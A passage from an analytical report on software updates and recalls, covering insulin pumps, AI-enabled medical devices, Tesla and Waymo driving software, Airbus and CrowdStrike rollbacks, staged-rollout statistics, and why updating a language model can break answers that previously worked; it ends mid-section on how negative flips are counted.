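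On iLet insulin pumps running software 1.4.2 or 1.4.3, readings from another company's glucose sensor, the Dexcom G7, could arrive late. The pump then switched to a mode in which it no longer adjusted insulin for high or low glucose unless the user entered readings by hand. In March 2026 the maker told customers to install version 1.4.4. The FDA did choose a change code here, "software change control". As with control units in cars, a test with one sensor model would not show how the pump behaves with another.

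### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorized hundreds of medical devices that use AI, and it can approve some plans for changing a device before the changes are made. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 of these devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. About three quarters were for radiology. By the end of August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the 903, or 4.8 percent. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days after authorization.

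*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports more recalls, affecting 60 of the 950 devices (6.3 percent) that the team matched to FDA records in November 2024. New recalls over three months are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two teams probably matched devices to recall entries differently.

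The risk of recall is highest soon after a device reaches the market. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 percent of devices have a recall within a year, another 3.1 percent have their first recall in the following two years, and 1.7 percent in the two years after that. This pattern fits original defects found once doctors start using the product. If updates were the main source of serious faults, the risk would probably not fall so quickly, since updates accumulate over a device's life. The pattern isn't conclusive, because makers may also update new devices more often, and a newly cleared device may itself be a modified version of an older one.

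The stated causes also give little sign that updates are a major problem. In Chen and colleagues' data, 68 of 162 recall records for AI-enabled devices have the code "software design" and only seven have a code that refers to a software change. Those seven are 9 percent of the AI records with any software code, about the same share as for other devices, though all the earlier doubts about the codes apply here too. Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recalls into five categories based on the makers' explanations. They classified 109 as diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 as delays or loss of function. Their figures for the other four categories leave at most two recalls in the category for changes after sale.

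Ren and colleagues instead used reports of problems with each device, from the FDA's adverse event database and from safety notices in 18 European countries. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports of use that differed from what the maker expected, 11 had reports of software problems and 10 had reports of wrong or unexpected output. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how devices were used most often triggered recalls, but the data don't establish this. A report about a device may not concern the fault that led to its recall, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports in either source.

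Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for standalone software. Some difference is expected because hardware adds more ways to fail. But makers of standalone software can also fix faults with updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues' study leaves these out. The low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that standalone AI software seldom fails.

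In both studies, devices with published clinical testing had fewer recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

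### How long device recalls stay open

The FDA's public recall entries give the number of products involved but no running count of those corrected, so completion rates like those for cars can't be calculated. The best substitute is the time a recall stays open. Of the 182 recalls of AI-enabled devices in Lee and colleagues' study, 108, or 59 percent, were unresolved in late November 2024. Twenty of those had been open for more than three years.

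These figures probably exaggerate the number of separate problems that persist. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device, so a single unresolved issue could account for several of the 20. Some of the 108 recalls were also recent, so the manufacturers had had little time to complete them. Still, an open recall involves more than unfinished paperwork, because the FDA defines it as one in which the firm has not yet corrected or removed all the products.

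Small recalls can stay open for a long time too. The March 2024 recall of Ivenix software covered 17 units. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion Pump LVP Software* (2024) still lists it as open, although Fresenius Kabi has since replaced the corrected version several times. The January 2025 recall of 23 systems is also open. The entries don't show whether some hospitals still run the old software or the company has yet to document that none do.

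Updating a hospital's pumps takes more steps than updating a Tesla. For version 5.10.2, a hospital first had to install new software on the server that manages its pumps. A company representative then sent the update to each pump, which displayed a prompt when a nurse went to shut it down. If the nurse pressed "Cancel", the pump kept the old version and displayed the prompt again at the next shutdown. Patients couldn't use the pump while the new software installed. These steps delay the fix, but they also give staff a chance to notice a bad update before every pump has it.

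Remote updates were rare in medicine until fairly recently. Kramer and colleagues examined 523 recalls from 2002 to 2010 that were attributed to software. Of these, 428 mentioned a software upgrade, but only 13 mentioned one that customers could get online, and none of those 13 was a Class I recall. For most Class I recalls, a company representative visited the site or the customer shipped the device back.

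Kramer and colleagues also tested how quickly a warning from outside the company would appear in the FDA's adverse event database. In July 2011 one of them reported a security flaw in a defibrillator's software, and the report took nine months to appear. A single report from 2011 is not a good guide to the system's speed today, but nine months is longer than the time between the letter recommending Ivenix version 5.10.2 and its recall.

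## Recalls of driver-assistance and driverless-car software

Recalls of driver-assistance and driverless-car software are the closest that vehicle records come to updates of AI models, because this software relies partly on neural networks, which learn from examples to recognize objects and predict what other road users will do. In most of the earlier recalls, engineers could eventually identify the fault, such as Ford's wrong brake file or Honda's flawed monitoring software, but the defect in driving software may be a pattern of behavior. Engineers can retrain the networks or add rules around them, but they often can't prove that an unwanted behavior is gone.

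### Tesla: an update meant to keep drivers attentive

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, called Autosteer, and requires the driver to stay attentive. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as NHTSA quotes the filing. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add more warnings.

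The update was supposed to make misuse harder. According to Tesla's list of changes, quoted by Teslarati, it made visual alerts more prominent and gave drivers a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off. It also added checks when drivers turned Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

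In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy is adequate. By then it knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also tested cars with the driver-monitoring cabin camera covered and found that driver warnings began the same way under the old and new software.

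The 20 crashes are weak evidence of whether the update helped, because two million cars drive a great many miles in four months. A fair comparison would need the number of crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more informative, though it only shows how the update performs with the camera covered. Drivers determined to misuse Autopilot may well cover the camera, and for them the warnings apparently started no sooner than before.

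NHTSA had other concerns too. Tesla had said that drivers must opt in to part of the remedy and can reverse it, Auto Dealer Today reported. The recall's 98 percent completion rate may therefore include many cars in which that part was never switched on. Tesla had also released later updates that "appear related" to NHTSA's concerns without making them part of the recall. If crashes became rarer afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the remedy or one of these updates was responsible.

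NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query. The original investigation, opened in August 2021, led to a recall after 28 months. Tesla has almost certainly replaced the software under review many times since 2024, so a finding may come too late to matter for the cars now on the road.

### Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026

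Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, owns its entire fleet of robotaxis, so it does not have to notify owners or follow up on missed appointments. It can update every car in about two weeks. Its recalls therefore raise more questions about whether the new software works than about whether it reaches every car.

Waymo's first two recalls, in 2024, followed collisions in Phoenix with a towed pickup truck and a telephone pole, and covered 444 and 672 cars respectively. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could drive into gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only versions older than the release of November 7, 2024, so the company seems to have had a corrected version for six months before it filed. The later recalls are listed here, with the number of cars and the main dates.

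| Behavior | Vehicles | First known event | Software fix complete | Recall filed | Reported again after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Sept. 22, 2025 | Nov. 17, 2025 | Dec. 10, 2025 | Yes |
| Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Apr. 20, 2026 | Pending at filing | May 6, 2026 | No fix yet at filing |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Apr. 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | By June 18, 2026 | Yes |
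| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not reported | Pending at filing | Nov. 19, 2026 | No fix yet at filing |
| Moving off despite police hand signals | 4,488 | Not reported | Before filing | Nov. 19, 2026 | Not reported |

### School buses: an update caused the behavior, and a fix did not end it

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to one of the company's updates.

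Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. The August 20, 2025 release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way, past the stop arm. As with Honda's hybrid module, engineers made an old feature dangerous by changing something else.

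Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an evaluation on October 17 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these cases. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. Counting from mid-September, detection took at most about six weeks, roughly as long as Volvo took with its brake fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behavior and no collisions.

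*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the company said in December it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance. But The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 illegal passings, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. The district wrote before Waymo filed the recall, so some of those five may have happened while the fix was still rolling out. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives the district's count as 20 in early January.

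Two more cases, on January 12 and 14, clearly came after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the January 12 case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus during the same stop.

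The car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer, not because of the fault that prompted Waymo's recall. The result for the children at the bus stop was the same, but correcting how the software weighs priority vehicles could not have prevented it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny (2026). That is encouraging, but citations miss some incidents, including the first known case.

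NHTSA's finding shows that the behavior continued, but not whether it became more or less common. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 24 in the following twelve, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 2. If there were instead 120 later incidents, the rate would have doubled. NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer. To compare the rates, they would also need to account for school holidays and fleet growth.

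### Floods and freeways: restricting where the cars drive

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company changed its maps and weather rules that same day to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This restriction is quick to apply because it doesn't depend on the software recognizing deep water, but it leaves the defect in place. NHTSA told Waymo it still had to describe a remedy and file an amended report.

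Waymo also restricted freeway driving after six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April. It lifted the restrictions once it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures, but on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

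Waymo restricted freeway driving again. From June 16, it installed software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so a recent update probably didn't introduce this fault. More likely, wider use exposed it. American Bazaar (2026) links Waymo's rapid expansion to the discovery of unusual situations that its cars handle badly.

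Less than five months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

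Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, which happened 11 times according to Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already corrected the hand-signal problem but was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

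Whether the closed-lane recall counts as a repeat depends on how one describes the defect. Waymo attributed it to "unusual circumstances", which suggests a new problem, whereas California's regulator treated the incidents as further instances of the same problem. Judged by what the cars did, both behaviors that Waymo tried to fix with new software between November 2025 and June 2026 came back. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is worse than the 13 percent repeat rate for vehicle software in general.

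### When a behavior becomes rarer but does not stop

In the earlier model, *s* was the chance that an update fixes a defect. For learned behavior, it makes more sense to treat *s* as the share of bad events that the update prevents. If cars illegally passed 10 of every 1,000 stopped school buses before an update and 2 of every 1,000 after it, *s* would be 0.8.

Even a large reduction in violations per car may not reduce the total number of violations, because fleets grow. Claims Journal links to a report that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If an update removed 80 percent of violations per car and the fleet then grew fivefold, there would be as many violations as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the new robotaxis replace. Children would be safer overall if the robotaxis replaced human drivers who pass school buses more often.

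There are several ways to decide that such a defect is fixed, and each has problems:

- **The known cause is gone.** Engineers can replay recordings of past incidents and check that the new software stays stopped. Waymo's filing describes its school-bus remedy in this way. But the January 12 passing would not count as a failure by this standard, even though a car passed a bus that was loading children.
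- **The behavior never happens.** This is what the traffic law requires, but no amount of testing can fully confirm it. A useful rule of thumb is that after *n* encounters without a violation, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean encounters, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000, and a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a day could pass nearly one of them illegally every day.
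- **The software does better than people.** Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. This is a reasonable way to judge how much danger robotaxis add to the roads. It is a poor way to judge an update, because a new release could make the cars much worse and still leave them ahead of the average driver.

The fairest way to judge whether an update removes more problems than it adds is to compare it with the software it replaced. Waymo wrote that the school-bus behavior "only manifested" with the August release, so a successful fix should at least have returned the rate of illegal passings to its level before that release. Waymo evidently tracks such rates, since a rise in them led its engineers to the fault, but its recall report doesn't include them. Regulators could check this directly if they had the number of stopped school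 buses the cars met, and the number they passed, for each release.

### What crash rates can show about an update

Waymo's main defense is its overall safety record. When announcing the school-bus recall in December 2025, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said the company has "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That means about 92 percent fewer such crashes, presumably for the same distance driven. Peña said Waymo would keep analyzing its cars' performance and making fixes.

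If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that the faults Waymo's updates introduced have not together made its cars more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers. The miles it covers probably include many driven on releases later found to be faulty. Counting recalls without considering miles driven can mislead, because a company that fixes small faults quickly and reports each one could have many recalls and a very safe fleet.

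But the figure doesn't show that successive releases make the cars safer. It compares Waymo with human drivers, so it could be the same even if updates had no effect or good and bad updates canceled out. Testing the company's claim would require crash rates for older and newer releases on similar roads. A trend over time could mislead, because Waymo has been adding cities and freeways, where the risks differ.

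Crashes are also too rare to measure the safety of one release well. Suppose the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes in a fleet is four during the two months that a release is in use. If the release raises the true risk by half, the expected number becomes six. But six or more crashes would occur about 21 percent of the time even if the risk had not changed, so a count of six would be weak evidence that the release was worse.

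Even complete crash data would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because no collision resulted when the update made Waymo's cars break a law that protects children. The violations were a much quicker signal. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first one about a week after most of the fleet had received the release, and the first citation linked to the behavior came three days later.

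## Staged rollout and rollback

Most of Waymo's cars already had the August 2025 release when the company's monitoring recorded the first school-bus violation. Makers can limit the damage from a release like that in two ways. In a staged rollout, they send the update to a small part of the fleet first and widen the release if no fault appears. In a rollback, they return the fleet to an earlier version. Staging works best for faults that appear often and soon after installation. Rollback works best when the faulty units still run and the old version still suits them.

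### How a staged rollout works

The details vary by company, but a typical staged rollout has five steps:

1. Employees install the update on the company's own cars, pumps or computers.
2. The maker sends it to a small share of customers' units, perhaps 1 percent. If it picks them at random, the rest of the fleet serves as a comparison group.
3. The maker waits for hours, days or weeks while it collects complaints and automatic fault reports.
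4. It checks the results against stop rules, which say what will halt the release. One rule might be any loss of braking, and another a crash rate twice that of the old version. It helps to write these rules beforehand, because a team that is behind schedule can easily explain away a few odd reports.
5. If nothing triggers a stop rule, the maker widens the release to perhaps 10 percent and then to everyone, with a new waiting period each time.

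The first groups to get an update are often not typical of the fleet. Employees may drive newer cars than customers, and volunteers may tolerate problems that others would report. Volvo's brake fault affected some older cars only if they had a replacement brake module, and a small trial group might include none of those cars.

### How large the first group has to be

Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* on each vehicle-day, meaning one vehicle in use for one day. The chance that *n* vehicle-days pass without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05. That happens when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So:

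Exposure needed ≈ 3 ÷ fault rate

The rule of thumb from the school-bus example also works in reverse. Detecting a fault that occurs once per 10,000 vehicle-days takes 30,000 vehicle-days of exposure. In a fleet of a million cars, a 1 percent trial group has 10,000 cars and reaches that total in three days.

A smaller group reduces the number of incidents that happen while the maker works out what is wrong, although it takes just as many incidents to notice the fault. If all million cars had this fault, it would occur about 100 times a day, so a five-day investigation would allow 500 more incidents, compared with five in the trial group. Investigations can take much longer than that. Volvo needed 29 days just to reproduce its brake fault.

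The waiting time grows quickly as faults become rarer. A fault that occurs once per million vehicle-days would require a 300-day wait in the same trial group, yet it would occur about once a day across the full fleet. If the maker hears about only one incident in ten, it has to wait ten times as long.

### Faults that a trial group misses

The formula assumes that one incident is enough to reveal the fault. That is reasonable for a car that loses its brakes, but many faults only make an existing problem more common. Suppose the old software already brakes for no reason once per 1,000 vehicle-days, and the new release adds one such event per 10,000 vehicle-days. The three-day trial would produce about 33 events instead of 30, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 10 percent rise with 95 percent probability, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, takes about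 1.1 million vehicle-days, or nearly four months with 10,000 cars.

A trial of any size can miss faults that take time to appear. If a program slowly fills a car's storage and fails after 60 days, a three-day trial won't reveal the problem even with a million cars. The season matters too, since robotaxis testing a release in July will meet few school buses.

A trial also fails if nobody considers the behavior a fault. In October 2020, Tesla sent early-access drivers a release that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed by Tesla, shows that the company decided on a recall on January 20, 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA that month. By then the feature had been in use for 457 days. The software was doing what its designers intended, so more test cars would not have helped.

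### How a rollback works

A rollback needs a stored copy of the earlier version. Many devices have two storage areas for software and install each update in the one not in use. They then restart from the new copy and, if it fails to start, can return to the old one without outside help.

For a rollback to work, the old version must also be able to read the current data. An update may convert settings or records to a new format that the earlier software can't use. The maker can restore a saved copy of the data, but the user then loses anything added since. The old version may also be incompatible with hardware or connected software that has changed to suit the new one.

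A unit that can't switch back by itself must also be able to receive the rollback instruction. This is easy for a provider of hosted AI models, which can keep the old version on its own servers. It is harder for a car parked underground and impossible for a computer that crashes before it connects.

Some devices refuse older versions on purpose, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known security flaw.

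### Tesla: a bad release withdrawn within a day

Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta software to a limited group of early-access drivers. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked by themselves. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes these faults to a lost connection between two on-board chips, which could occur when a car came out of a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could assign negative speeds to other vehicles.

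The first reports came in on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on the others, returned their software to an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight and started releasing it on Monday morning.

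By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars then listed had the corrected version, according to Tesla's original filing. According to the amended filing, which lists 11,728 cars, all of them had it by November 12. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes.

Detection took less than a day, compared with 47 days for Volvo's brake fault. The Tesla fault was obvious to anyone who experienced it, and the drivers knew they were trying out unfinished software. The cars also remained connected, so Tesla could reach them. However, the quick response left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived.

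### Airbus: the previous version as the cure

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), states that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa, and that 22 people had minor injuries.

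Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. On November 28, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) warned that solar flares could disturb this computer when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions were not vulnerable. The alert told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and regulators in Europe and the United States made this mandatory the same day.

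New software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Designers protect against this, for example by storing three copies of critical data or by having several channels make the same calculation and outvote a wrong one. Daniels, who helped write an aviation software standard, suspects that L104 added functions without enough of this protection, but this is a guess. The cause of the incident is not settled. In July 2026, the European aviation regulator EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

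The rollback required a mechanic at every aircraft, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work per plane. Even so, Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, so over 98 percent were done in three days. Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot recall took about a year to reach the same percentage.

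The law explains much of the difference. An airline could not carry passengers on an aircraft with the affected software, whereas US car owners can ignore a recall. Airlines also have their own mechanics, and many did the work during overnight stops. Fixing the aircraft so quickly disrupted some passengers' travel. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled about 90 flights, and that Avianca stopped selling tickets until December 8.

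According to Aviation Week, about 1,000 of the oldest affected planes had received new hardware to run the new software, and mechanics would have to put the old hardware back. Airbus's count three days later suggests that the swap went faster than expected or that fewer planes needed it.

The rollback also removed a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes L104 as a way to reduce the threat of losing control in flight. It limited how far the nose could rise in one backup mode and kept other protections working after certain failures. Airlines gave up these protections to remove a fault that could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure. EASA's July directive accepts later versions without the fault, so a corrected version could restore the protections.

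Airbus was offering L104 to airlines by February 2024, about 20 months before the incident. The software therefore spread through the fleet much as it would in a very slow staged rollout, but there is no public sign that anyone noticed the problem before the incident.

### CrowdStrike: a quick withdrawal that came too late

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file reached enough computers to cause one of the largest computer outages in history. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

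The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file, but it did little for those that had already crashed. Administrators had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by July 29, ten days later. The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

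The root cause was a mismatch that had existed since February. A new detection feature was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first four rules that CrowdStrike released for the feature used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to read that input, and the four releases succeeded without testing what would happen if it did. The July 19 file was the first to require a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

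CrowdStrike already staged its program releases. It tested them internally, then sent them to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But its configuration files skipped these stages and went to everyone at once. A customer who had stayed on an older version could still receive the faulty file if that version included the new feature.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates on a small scale first, then in further stages with a waiting period after each, and rolling them back if problems appear. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reported that company executive Adam Meyers testified to Congress, "we are now treating the content updates as code".

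### Which of these faults a small trial would have caught

For each fault, the rough exposure per report is the number of units times the days in use, divided by the number of reports. Three times that exposure gives a 95 percent chance of at least one report. The table includes the Jeep and Volvo updates from 2025.

| Fault | Unit-days per report | Unit-days needed | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
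| CrowdStrike, crash | Far below 1 | A few machines | Minutes |
| Tesla 10.3, false braking | 300 | 900 | 1 day |
| Jeep, loss of drive power | 480 | 1,500 | 1.5 days |
| Volvo, loss of braking | 206,000 | 620,000 | 20 months |
| Airbus, pitch-down | 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 15 years |

These figures are rough. The Tesla figure uses one day of exposure, the Jeep figure uses four, and the Volvo figure uses the 18 days before the first report. All three count every car as having the update from the start. The Airbus figure is based on the assumption that the number of aircraft with L104 grew steadily to 6,000 over 600 days. The Volvo and Airbus rows are each based on a single report, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower. Solar activity also varies, which makes an average rate less meaningful for Airbus.

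Even so, these errors are too small to explain the gap between the third and fourth rows. A trial with 1,000 units would probably have caught the CrowdStrike, Tesla and Jeep faults within two days, but probably not the two that threatened control of a moving vehicle in unusual conditions. For faults like those, makers have to rely on analysis and testing before release, and on a fast rollback afterwards.

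### The cost of waiting

Whether a staged rollout reduces harm depends on how the old and new faults compare, as in the break-even calculation, because most of the fleet keeps the old defect during the trial. Suppose that defect causes one incident per 100,000 vehicle-days. In the million-car fleet, a three-day trial on 1 percent of cars delays the fix for the other 990,000, which allows about 30 incidents. Suppose also that one update in twenty has a new fault like the one in the earlier example, where the trial prevented about 495 incidents during the investigation. Staging would then prevent an average of about 25 incidents per update, so it would do slightly more harm than releasing to everyone at once. If incidents from the new fault were twice as serious, staging would be clearly better.

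A staged rollout is riskier for security fixes because once the first group has the fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Everyone still waiting may then be easier to attack.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models when system administrators should install a security patch. The risk that the patch is faulty falls over time as other users discover its problems, while the risk of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw it fixes. The best time to install is roughly when the two risks are equal. Based on records of past patches, the paper suggests waiting either 10 or 30 days after release.

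That advice works only if someone else installs the patch sooner. If everyone waited ten days, the faults would appear ten days later. A staged rollout avoids this problem because the maker decides who goes first. The numbers are also nearly 25 years old. Attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws may leave much less time to patch, so the best delay could now be far shorter than ten days.

CrowdStrike's customers can now take new files immediately, take them later or hold them back. Meyers told Congress that customers who wait risk lacking the latest information about threats, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports 10 to 12 updates a day. If each had a one-day trial, about a dozen trials would be under way at any time, and it would be harder to tell which update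 had caused a new problem.

Even urgent fixes can go through a short trial, because the first part of a trial is the most useful. If a fault occurs at a rate of *p* per unit-day, the chance of seeing it within *n* unit-days is 1 − *e*^(−*np*), which rises steeply at first for common faults and then levels off. An hour on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, and would have delayed the new threat detection for other customers by only an hour.

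## Why updating a language model can break behaviour that worked

Engineers traced CrowdStrike's crash to one missing input, but an update that makes some of a language model's answers worse usually has no single faulty line. This is because training changes a great many weights at once, and every answer depends on them.

### Why a change to the weights spreads

In each training step, a program gives the model some example text and checks what probability the model assigns to the next fragment. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that probability, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the example more likely. The procedure doesn't reserve weights for particular topics, so a step that improves answers about tax law can also change answers about cooking.

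A toy model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows how training on one question can break the answer to another. Suppose the model answers question A correctly if *x* + *y* is above zero, and question B correctly if *x* − 2*y* is above zero. With *x* = −0.5 and *y* = −0.3, A scores −0.8 and B scores 0.1, so the model gets only B right. Training only on A raises both weights by the same amount, because both count equally towards A's score. If each weight rises by 0.5, A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.4, so the model now gets A right and B wrong.

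B was vulnerable because its score was barely above zero. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the same weakness in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. If the margin between two categories is small, a slight shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Something similar happens in real language models during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow tasks and measured the changes in their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The changes on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on separate test prompts.

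Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. This takes fewer computing resources, but the adapter is active for every prompt, so it can also change behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change.

### How to count the answers that got worse

A negative flip is a test item that the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong. Researchers commonly calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues divide the number of flips by the total number of test items (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020). Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of items that the old model got right (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026).

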